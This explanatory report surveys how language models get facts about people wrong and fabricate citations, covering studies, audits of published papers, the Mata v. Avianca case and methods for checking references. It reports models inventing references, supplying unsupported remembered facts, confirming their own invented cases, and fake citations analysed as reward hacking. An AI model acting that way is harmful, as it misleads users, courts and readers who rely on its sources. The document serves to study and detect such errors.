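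Files also leave things out. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested how models handle these gaps. They wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared the names of 995 widely known public figures. Some texts contradicted the public figure's real details, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others mentioned only something like joining a choir. They asked three models to label each person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender using only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to choose "cannot determine". For comparison, they ran the same texts with invented names.

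When the text contradicted the celebrity's details, all three models ignored what they had learned about the celebrity. When the text omitted these details, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never supplied a remembered occupation, age or country. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the occupation in 17.0% of cases, the age bracket in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%, but never did this for the invented names. For example, it gave Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment when told only that she likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden.

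Of Luna's 359 unsupported labels, 354 were true of the celebrity, so looking them up would confirm nearly all of them, even though the person in the text could be anyone with that name. A reader has to compare the labels with the file to find the problem.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When Wang and Song offered Luna a bonus for every specific answer, the effect on occupation rose from 17.0 to 29.3 percentage points. A warning that experts would check the labels and remove inaccurate annotators raised it to 25.7 points, even though the warning was ostensibly meant to demand accuracy. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that giving no credit for "I don't know" in grading encourages guessing. A form that requires an entry in every field may well have a similar effect.

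Two simple measures reduced the effect to zero. One was reminding the models that the person might share a name with a public figure but was somebody else, and the other was replacing the name with a placeholder. The reminder lowered Luna's accuracy at reading a person's gender from the pronouns in the text from 85.9% to 77.7%. With the placeholder, all three models identified the gender correctly every time.

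Few job applicants share a celebrity's name, so Luna's error should be rare in ordinary files. But all three models also sometimes inferred gender from the name when the text gave no clue, whether the name was famous or invented. Luna did so in about a third of cases, Claude in 14% and Gemini in 7%.

Models have been found to follow the text when it contradicts their memory. This helps keep summaries faithful, but it also means that a summary of a CV is likely to repeat a false degree listed there.

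### Information that used to be true

Outdated statements are harder to notice than other errors because a real source often supports them. Without search, a model can only report what was true before its training cutoff, and its memory may also favour older facts over newer ones. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, treats a personal fact in a model as an association between a person, a property and a value, such as a woman, "employer" and a company's name. The association doesn't include a date. If the training text contains many pages from her ten years at one company and a single notice of her move to another, the old association is probably stronger.

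Search can supply the newer page, but only if it ranks highly enough for the model to read it. Older pages may outrank it because an old profile has had years to collect links, and there may be dozens of articles from when the person was in the news. Many pages also describe an old situation in the present tense. A 2019 conference biography that begins "She is the finance director of" will still begin that way after she has left the job.

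The Solheim example shows how hard it can be to tell whether a job has ended. Zhu's reference record lists nine positions as continuing "to present", but Zhu collected the data in the autumn of 2025. The system's biography gives an end date of December 2023 for one of them, adviser to the World Resources Institute, yet the scoring counted the two entries as a full match.

A system can reduce such errors by comparing dates. Chen and colleagues built one that replaces a stored fact when it finds more recent evidence and deletes facts that new evidence refutes. This works only if somebody has published the newer fact. People change jobs, marry and divorce without any announcement, and a newspaper that reported a criminal charge may never report the acquittal. Every page the model retrieves can then be accurate for its date, and the model can summarise each one correctly, but the statement that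 a man "faces fraud charges" is still false if a court acquitted him last year. An answer that gives the date of the charge and adds that the search found no outcome would be true and more useful.

### How often models get facts about people wrong

For a time, the best-known figures came from PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test of questions about people. In April 2025, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* reports that o4-mini hallucinated in 48% of its responses on the test, three times the rate of the older o1. o4-mini was a small, cheap model, and both it and o3 are now several generations old.

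More recent results are better, but they do not isolate facts about people. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. This is a general rate, so comparing it with the 48% would be misleading. There are also doubts about how OpenAI measured it. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain that the model's system card, where OpenAI reports its safety tests, does not always explain them properly. Fortune mentions the internal hallucination benchmark in connection with this complaint.

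A newer model does not always do better. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, which a model answers without documents. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Someone who asks about an obscure person may therefore get a false answer where the older model would have declined to answer.

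The wording of a question also matters. For example, "Why did the mayor resign?" contains a false premise if the mayor is still in office. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 80.0% on a test of rejecting false premises, which means it failed to reject about one in five.

Tests that do concern people measure quite different things:

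| Test | People | What it scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | People with publicly available facts | Responses with a hallucination | 48% for o4-mini |
| Zhu, with search | 400 politicians | Listed events that were correct | 75% to 91% |
| Zhu, with search | The same | Known events that the system found | 28% to 70% |
| Zhu, with search | The same | Listed events also correct in month and exact title | 43% to 61% |
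| Chen and colleagues, no search | 30 researchers | Facts that were true and about the right person | 0% to 7% |
| Chen and colleagues, search | The same | The same | 3% to 71% |
| Chen and colleagues, search and reasoning | The same | The same | 2% to 92% |

In Zhu's test, the systems missed far more events than they got wrong. An omission can also mislead, for instance if a biography includes an accusation but leaves out the inquiry that dismissed it. The test is harder than answering an ordinary question, because it counts only facts that are missing from the politician's Wikipedia article.

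However, its measure of correctness is more lenient. When a system lists an event that is missing from the reference record, another model checks the event against passages the system itself saved, so an outdated or false page could count as support. Zhu also had an independent search service check 2,243 of the accepted facts, and 82 (3.7%) were false.

Most of the systems did worse on politicians from outside the United States. Grok 4 Fast's overall score fell from 0.77 to 0.71, and the score of the smaller of two Alibaba Qwen models fell from 0.51 to 0.41. The Qwen model's relative drop of 19% was the largest among the search systems' overall scores for finding events, although Zhu mentions drops of up to about 40%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, starting from the politicians' Wikipedia articles, did slightly better on the foreign group, but that difference could be due to chance. The two groups also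 held different offices, since the Americans were members of Congress and the others were cabinet ministers.

Language probably explains part of the gap. Zhu found that models that lost more accuracy when reading non-English passages also did worse on foreign politicians. Even without searching, models have trouble judging facts in some languages. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested how well the probabilities a model assigns to statements separate true ones from false ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.78 in English but 0.58 in Hindi.

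Nearly all of these results concern public figures, but background checks are typically run on private individuals. Chen and colleagues tested models on people somewhat closer to that case, 30 researchers who had each been first author on a paper at a computer science conference and had agreed to take part. The models received only a name and a main affiliation. With search and reasoning, 92% of the facts from OpenAI's GPT-4o were true and about the right person, compared with 4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human experts scored 100%. Current models would probably do better, but the results show that web search alone does not make answers about a little-known person reliable.

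These researchers were unusually easy to check. Chen and colleagues chose them partly because academics leave detailed public records, while a warehouse worker or a nurse may have almost none. Models also learn less about people with few public records. According to Staufer, models often group rarely mentioned people into clusters, which limits how well they can reproduce details unique to one person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also states that the company filters its training data partly to reduce personal information. This protects privacy but makes the model more dependent on what the search returns.

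### How small error rates add up

Many tests report an error rate per question or per statement, whereas a reader usually gets an answer with many statements. Suppose that a biography contains 20 statements and each has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.98^20 = 0.668

The chance of at least one error is therefore 1 − 0.668 = 0.332, or about 33%. It depends heavily on the length of the answer:

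| Chance that each statement is right | 5 statements | 10 statements | 20 statements | 50 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 98% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 99% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 39% |

A 20-statement biography has a 95% chance of containing no errors only if each statement is right about 99.7% of the time.

OpenAI's results show the same pattern. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* reports, using figures from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), that GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. If errors were independent and all major, these figures would imply about seven claims per response. Many responses probably contain more claims than that, which suggests that errors cluster or that some were minor.

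Statements about a person are seldom independent. If a model has correctly identified the person's employer, for example, it has probably found the right person, so the job title is more likely to be right too. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) account for this when deciding which generated biographies to accept. They multiply the chance that the first claim is right by the chance that the second is right if the first is, and so on for each later claim.

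The 33% can therefore be too high or too low for a particular system, even if 98% of its statements are right. At one extreme, a system uses a namesake's page for 2% of its biographies, takes all 20 statements from it, and makes no other mistakes. Only 2% of its biographies contain an error, but every statement in those is wrong. At the other extreme, no biography contains more than one error, and 40% contain one. Both systems average 0.4 errors per biography. Confirming that the source is about the right person would catch all of the first system's errors, but a reviewer would have to check every statement to find the second system's errors.

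## How often models fabricate citations, and how many are published

Citations are easier to score than biographies because a checker can look each one up. Researchers have checked hundreds of thousands of references written by models, and the share they count as fabricated ranges from under 1% to about 95%. The share depends on the model, the field, the wording of the request, whether the model can search, and the rule for deciding that a reference does not exist.

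### Answers from memory

The best-known early test is in Walters and Wilder's *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023). They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), they found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Many of the fabricated references had real researchers' names and invented titles.

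Naser then tested ten newer models, all small or mid-sized and without search. They produced 69,557 citations on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. By Naser's main measure, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fabricated 11.4% of its citations, far less than the older GPT-4o-mini (45.3%). But Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 56.8%, more than the older Haiku 3.5 (48.8%).

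In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and obtained 331,809 that they could check. Fabrication rates ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. GPT-5 fabricated 50.9% of its references, more than four times the rate for GPT-5-mini in Naser's test. GPT-5 is unlikely to be that much worse than GPT-5-mini, so most of the gap probably comes from the design of the tests.

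The studies differed in how many references they required. Xu and colleagues demanded exactly 10, 20 or 30 per answer, so a model that could recall only six real references could meet the requirement only by inventing the rest. Naser asked for at least eight but told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed. GPT-5-mini produced about half as many citations as most of the other models, so it may have followed the second instruction at the expense of the first.

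Fabrication rates also vary by field. The models Naser tested fabricated 26.6% of references in AI and 50.1% in structural engineering, where more of the literature is behind paywalls. In Xu and colleagues' test, the average rate ranged from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries. Naser also cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess most about facts that appear rarely in their training text.

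Fabrication is more common among references to recent papers. Among the references that Xu and colleagues collected, 27.6% of those dated 2000 were fabricated, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. All ten models that Naser tested fabricated more citations when asked for recent advances than when asked for foundational papers, by 12 to 24 percentage points. The average rates were 74.1% for recent advances and 55.0% for foundational papers. Both are well above the 41.7% for all of Naser's citations, probably because some other prompts supplied a list of real papers to choose from. The overall rates may therefore understate how often these models fabricate citations from memory alone.

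Naser's control prompt told the models not to cite any papers, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a citation. Naser also concludes from this that models fabricate citations only when someone asks for them, but the control didn't test what models do when a user says nothing about sources.

### How the definition changes the rate

The measured rate of fabrication can depend more on the rule for accepting a match than on the choice of model. Naser compared each citation with its closest match in three scholarly databases and scored the match out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and year. A citation counted as real only if it scored at least 80.

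That rule rejected many references to real works. When Naser had a model with web search look up 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, it judged 71 of them genuine. Accepting everything from 65 upwards lowers Haiku 4.5's rate from 56.8% to 22.8%, and the rate for all ten models from 41.7% to 17.4%. Naser's breakdown of the rejected citations allows the same calculation for still looser rules:

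| Score below which a citation counts as fabricated | Share of the 69,557 citations |
|---|---|
| 80 | 41.7% |
| 65 | 17.4% |
| 50 | 4.5% |
| 30 | 2.5% |

The 41.7% figure includes many corrupted citations. The 2.5% figure leaves out many invented ones, because a made-up title built from a field's stock phrases shares words with real titles.

Xu and colleagues compared only titles, and accepted a citation if its title was at least 90% similar to a real one. They checked 400 rejected citations by hand and found that 392 were invalid, so the high rates they found do not seem to result from an overly strict matching rule.

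### Answers with search

Models invent far fewer works when they can search, but the errors that remain are harder to see. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three open-weight models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) access to ten biomedical databases and asked them about unsolved research questions. About 35 of the 4,863 identifiers the models cited, or 0.7%, led to no record. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because it included temporary database failures.

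A language model then compared each claim with the title and abstract of the cited record. It classified 15.9% of the records as not supporting the claim, while a second model classified 10.6% that way. Medical experts have not yet resolved the difference. One answer gave roughly the right efficacy for a COVID-19 vaccine but linked to an eye study that never mentions vaccines.

The 0.7% figure probably understates how often the models fabricate citations. PubMed, the main index of medical literature, numbers its records roughly in sequence, so a made-up number will usually belong to some paper. Jeong's check would count such a citation as real but unsupported. GLM-5.1 had the most identifiers that matched no record, and these were mostly clinical trial numbers, far fewer of which are in use, relative to the possible numbers, than PubMed's.

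Results also vary between systems. *BizSage* (2026) compares research agents, which search and write with little supervision, on twenty literature surveys each. The developers found no invented works among their own agent's 894 citations, but found five among InternAgent-1.5's and two among EvoScientist's. About 40% of InternAgent-1.5's real citations came from unrelated fields, a problem that checking whether the works exist would not reveal. Jeong mentions a much higher fabrication rate in mathematics, where Son and colleagues found that about 54% of references were fabricated.

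*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* examines the web addresses cited by ten models and agents with search, mostly from 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses did not work and had no copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which suggests that the pages never existed. The paper calls these rates lower bounds, but some of the pages may have existed without being archived.

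Of the web addresses cited by agents that run many searches and write long reports, 10.7% had probably never existed, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. The whole gap comes from Google's agent, which cited about 113 addresses per answer and had a rate of 13.3%. The rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%.

When a user names a real paper and asks for its reference, the problem is usually that the model gets some of the details wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three search-enabled models and found that 83.6% of the individual details were correct, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every detail.

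*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) lists a rate of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents. The figure comes from a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, who counted answers that were wrong or cited a source that did not support them. It does not measure how often the tools invent cases.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests, and the current ones probably fabricate citations less often. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* gives a reason to doubt that better search alone will end the problem. Post-training rewards answers that look well supported, and a fabricated citation looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who does not check it.

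### Two large audits of published papers

Tests show what models write. How much of it reaches print also depends on whether authors, moderators and reviewers remove it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. A program looked up each title in an index built from two large databases. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and repaired badly extracted titles. The last step was a search of Google Scholar.

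Some titles still had no match, but that was also true before ChatGPT existed, because databases have gaps and software misreads references. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the increase over the rate before 2023. Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 references used to have no match and that 89 now have none. The researchers would attribute the additional 39, or 0.39% of references, to language models, but they could not tell which 39 of the 89 were fabricated.

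In August 2025, the excess was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science and law. That amounts to about 12,700 fabricated references in one month. Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 for all of 2025.

Existing safeguards removed only a minority of fabricated citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations submitted to arXiv passed moderation, which is not designed to check reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

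Topaz and colleagues published the other large audit as a letter in The Lancet in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they took 2.5 million open-access papers that entered PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026 and compared each reference with the PubMed record for its identifier. If the two disagreed, their system searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classed the reference as fabricated only if none of the four had it.

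An analysis of PubMed-indexed papers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives 4,406, apparently with two digits swapped.) The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Review articles, which doctors often read instead of the original studies, had a rate 57% higher than other papers.

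Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references. The worst example that CIDRAP describes is a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were invented. The invented references fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors. According to a statement from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the audit's researchers works, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit.

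### Why the two totals are so far apart

Zhao and colleagues' estimate for one year is about 36 times Topaz and colleagues' count for three. Part of this is a difference in scope, since Zhao and colleagues also covered preprints in physics, computer science and social science. But a large gap remains within PubMed Central. At the end of 2025, Topaz and colleagues were finding 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper, so the rate is

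51.3 / (10,000 × 39) = 0.00013, or 0.013% of references

Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central a few months earlier was 0.27%, about twenty times as high.

The choice of which references to check probably explains much of the remaining difference. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026) notes that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of the total. A nonexistent work has no identifier of its own, so it could enter their sample only if a model, an author or a publisher's software had given it another paper's identifier. The excluded 23% therefore probably contains most of the fabricated references.

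The two methods also err in different directions. Topaz and colleagues counted individual references and used several filters to avoid accusing authors wrongly. They estimate that 91% of the 4,046 references they flagged are fabricated, so about 360 would be false alarms. But Practical Neurology points out that they did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that their system finds. Their total is best read as a minimum.

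Zhao and colleagues' method does not require deciding whether each reference is fabricated, so it can include cases that no filter would confirm. It also counts anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022, such as more citations of obscure sources. They have evidence that language models are the main cause. On arXiv, the rate was higher in subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, and in individual papers with such signs. Their estimate is the better guide to the size of the problem, but it is not evidence against any particular author.

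### Audits with a check by hand

Smaller audits have combined automatic searches with human checks. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from six conferences on language processing. They searched for references that mentioned arXiv or the field's own conferences but had no close match, then checked the candidates by hand. They found 20 affected papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, or 0.28% and 2.59% of each year's papers. At EMNLP, the last conference of 2025, the share was 3.70%, and most of the affected papers were in the main conference or its companion volume.

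Xu and colleagues audited 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. The share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. The earlier figures show that untraceable references existed before language models. For example, a security paper from 2022 cites a 2021 conference paper that does not appear in that conference's proceedings.

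In all these audits, most automatic alarms were false:

| Audit | Flagged by software | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 2,950 papers | 295 papers (10%) |
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 references | 739 references (29%) |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | 464 references | 30 references (6%) |

Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabricated reference in only 5% of the papers with one flagged reference, but in every paper with nine or more. *Testing Our Foundations*, which uses a cautious definition and covers a small field, also reports an increase, from 3 hallucinated references in 2025 to 17 in 2026 at SIGCSE, the main conference on computing education.

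### Court filings and official reports

Court filings have no equivalent of these audits. The usual source is a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, which lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. It listed more than 500 decisions by November 2025. An error appears there only if an opponent or judge noticed it and the court wrote about it, so the database cannot show what share of filings contain fabricated cases.

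Mata v. Avianca made the problem widely known. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to look for decisions that supported his client's position. It supplied several, including Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, supposedly from a federal appeals court. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on March 1, 2023, without looking up the decisions.

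Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find several of the cases. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to file copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, and the lawyers filed the text it produced for the decisions. Castel asked the clerk of the appeals court about Varghese, and the clerk found no such case. The volume and page number in the citation belonged to a different decision.

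In June 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every real judge named as an author of the invented decisions. The lawyers could have caught the error at least twice, before filing and after Avianca's reply, because a search for the case names would have found nothing. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and the reply was yes.

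Large firms with more resources have had the same trouble. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 New York Times report in which Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, attributes errors in a court filing to AI hallucinations.

Fabricated references have also reached official reports. Retraction Watch found at least 14 in a World Bank paper on obesity trends, and Zhao and colleagues mention fake citations in a US government report on children's health. In October 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay the Australian government part of its fee for a report on welfare compliance, after Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. Nobody has measured how common fabricated references are in official reports. Zhao and colleagues expect higher rates in government reports and legal filings than in science, because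 science has better indexes and more layers of review. That seems plausible for reports but less so for filings, because opposing lawyers have a stronger motive to look up each other's cases than most peer reviewers have to check references.

### Who gets the credit

A fabricated citation that names a real researcher is also a false statement about that person. In 2025, a journal published a citation that listed Ivan Oransky as the author of a work that does not exist. Oransky co-founded Retraction Watch, which reports on withdrawn papers.

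Zhao and colleagues tried to match the author names in fabricated arXiv references with real researchers in the same field. These names were 22.2% less likely than those in ordinary references to belong to anyone with a publication record. The researchers who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers named in real references from the same month and field, and were somewhat more likely to have male names. One would expect this if models build references from the names that appear most often in their training text.

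The real references that models choose may have the same bias. The other references in papers with fabricated citations also favoured prominent researchers, and Naser found that the real papers models cited typically had hundreds of citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields. This bias may affect careers more than the fabrications do, because real references far outnumber invented ones.

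Senior authors whose arXiv papers cited non-existent works had 62.1% fewer publications before 2023 than comparable authors. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of such citations, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list before submission.

### How fabricated works enter the indexes

Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, so a fabricated reference in a published paper can get its own entry. Sakai and colleagues found such an entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly a 2024 conference paper by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang. The conference published no such paper, but at least two real papers cite it. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. Some of the fabricated references that Topaz and colleagues identified are already cited in systematic reviews, which clinicians use to decide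 on treatment.

The most repeated error in Xu and colleagues' audit, a wrong subtitle for a real paper on image recognition called AugMix, appears in 16 conference papers. They traced it to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions. An author could have copied the citation from there without ever using a language model. A bad reference is therefore evidence that the author did not open the source, but it doesn't prove that a model wrote the reference.

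Contaminated indexes also make fabricated references harder to count. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, and Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated only if Google Scholar had no record of it. Neither count will include an invented work that enough authors have copied.

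## How to check a citation

Because fabricated references can enter Google Scholar, a sound check relies on the publisher's or court's own record. It takes four steps, in this order:

| Step | Where to look | What failure looks like | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | Publisher's site, Crossref, PubMed or OpenAlex; for cases, the court's records | Other works cite it, but nobody holds a copy | A copy or publisher's record turns up, or repeated searches fail |
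| Do the details belong together? | The record that the identifier leads to | The record has another title or other authors | Every detail matches, or another version explains the difference |
| Does it support the claim? | The full text | The passage is missing, weaker or about something else | The checker can give the page and passage |
| Does it still stand? | Publisher's page, PubMed and the Retraction Watch database; for cases, a citator | A retraction notice, or a later decision that overrules the case | The latest notices are clear, and the checker has noted the date |

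Most scholarly publishers register their articles' DOIs (digital object identifiers, permanent codes for individual works) with Crossref. OpenAlex is a free index of research in all fields. A citator, such as Shepard's or KeyCite, lists later decisions that affect a case.

A failed search in one database is weak evidence that a citation is fabricated. Rao and Callison-Burch gave models a lookup tool that draws on Crossref, PubMed and other databases, and 11.1% of its lookups found nothing, although all the papers in the test were real. For AI papers the figure was 18.2%, partly because the databases lack many workshop papers and preprints. Zhao and colleagues examined real references that their program had failed to match, and found that usually the source was not academic or software had misread the title. After a failed search, it is worth retyping the title by hand, then looking in the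 journal's table of contents or on the website of the organisation that issued the document.

*Testing Our Foundations* does not treat a reference as hallucinated just because it omits details such as the authors or venue. If searches fail to find the work but nothing in the reference is provably false, the reference should be labeled "unverified", and whoever cited the work should supply a copy. The copy has to come from the publisher or the court, because a chatbot can fabricate one, as ChatGPT did in *Mata v. Avianca*.

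Author, venue and year are the most useful details to compare in the second step. Rao and Callison-Burch found that these tend to be wrong together when a model has retrieved the wrong paper. But only 14 of the 1,372 faulty references in their test were clear cases of this, while 895 had just one or two wrong details. Most mismatches therefore need correcting and don't suggest that anyone invented the work. A different year may come from another version of the paper, since many papers appear first as preprints and later in journals.

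In the third step, it helps to write the claim as one sentence, with its numbers and the group it applies to, before opening the source. A passage can contain the right figure and still be the wrong source for it. For example, Naser's paper gives a fabrication rate for GPT-3.5 that comes from Walters and Wilder, so a careful writer would cite them instead. In a court decision, the passage may come from a dissent or from the judge's summary of one side's argument.

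### A valid identifier that leads to another paper

Suppose a chatbot supplies this reference, made up here for illustration, for the claim that few students check the sources a chatbot gives them:

The citation to check lists "Reference checking among students who use ChatGPT", by E. Marsh and D. Okafor, as article 14045 in volume 13 of *Scientific Reports*, published in 2023, with a DOI ending in 41032-5.

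The DOI opens a page on the journal's website, and the journal, year, volume and article number all match. But the page is for Walters and Wilder's *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, so the title and both authors in the citation are wrong, which a hurried reader might miss.

Either Marsh and Okafor wrote a real paper that was cited with the wrong DOI, or the paper does not exist. The checker searches Crossref, OpenAlex and PubMed for the exact title, then for the two authors' names together, and finds nothing. The journal's own index lists article 14045 of volume 13 as a paper by Walters and Wilder. Because repeated searches have not found the cited paper and some details in the reference are provably false, the checker can call it fabricated and stop searching.

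Repairing the reference by putting in Walters and Wilder's names would be a mistake, because their paper measures how often ChatGPT invents references, not how often students check them. The writer has to find a different source for the claim or drop it.

### Why the model's own confirmation is weak evidence

As the Mata case showed, a model may confirm its own invention. The associations that made an invented title likely also make it seem plausible when the user asks about it, and by then the title is part of the conversation. Telling the model to search may not help either. *CiteAudit* found that models did not reliably search when told to, and that the sources of their evidence were hard to trace.

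Asking the original question again in a new conversation gives somewhat better evidence, because a model is more likely to repeat a real title than an invented one. When Naser ran each prompt three times, 28.6% of the citations that appeared in only one run matched a database record, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two. Agreement between models was even stronger evidence, with match rates of 16.5% for titles that only one model produced and 95.6% for titles that three or more produced.

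Agreement between related models is weaker evidence that a cited work exists than agreement between unrelated ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the titles cited by GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano was 0.54, while most pairs of models scored between 0.15 and 0.25. A reader can use repetition across models to decide which references to look up first, but still has to look up each one.

### How automated checkers work

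Automated checkers mostly handle the first two steps. They split each entry in the reference list into title, authors, year and so on, then look up the identifier or title in one or more databases. Because references rarely match a record letter for letter, the checkers use fuzzy matching, which scores how closely the entry resembles the nearest record.

Naser's 100-point score shows how this can go wrong. The 60 points for the title depend on the number of words that the two titles have in common, divided by the number of different words in both. *Attention Is All You Need* is a real paper from 2017 that introduced the design behind most language models. A reference to "Attention Is What You Need" has four words in common with it, out of six different words. If the authors and year are right and earn their 20 points each, the score is

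60 × 4/6 + 20 + 20 = 80

That is just enough for the rule to accept it. A genuine reference that omits a subtitle containing half the title's words gets 60 × 1/2 + 20 + 20 = 70 and fails. Raising the threshold would catch the altered title but reject more genuine references.

Some developers add a language model to judge doubtful cases. *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs* (Misra and Udandarao, 2026) describes a simple system that tries an exact match, then searches for similar records, and finally has a small model compare the reference with the best candidates. In a pilot with about 200 citations, exact matching caught about 65% of the hallucinated ones, and the search for similar records caught about 75%. With the model added, about 80% of the references that the system flagged were hallucinated.

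*CiteAudit*'s more elaborate system first compares a reference with those it has already verified and accepts a very close match. Otherwise it opens the top Google results, and a model accepts the reference only if the title, authors, venue and identifier match those pages. If they don't, the system checks Google Scholar, publishers' pages and DOI records before it flags the reference. It therefore runs its slowest searches only on doubtful references, but the first step could accept a reference that differs from a verified one by a single word.

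### How well they perform

Two figures matter for any checker, the share of bad references it catches and the share of genuine ones it wrongly flags. Tests of several checkers give very different combinations:

| Checker | Who tested it | Bad references caught | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CiteAudit*'s system | Its developers | 95% | 5% |
| GPTZero | *CiteAudit*'s developers | 72% | 47% |
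| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | Badalova and Mayr | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | Badalova and Mayr | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | Badalova and Mayr | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 55% | 28% |
| DOI lookup alone | Kim and colleagues | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | Kim and colleagues | 97% | 48% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kim and colleagues | 99% | 4% |

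The groups tested different references, so small differences between their results mean little. *CiteAudit*'s figures come from 3,356 references in real manuscripts. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) used only 104 references from three documents and counted wrong venues and DOIs as problems, along with invented works. HalRef is built for papers in one conference's format, which may have lowered its score.

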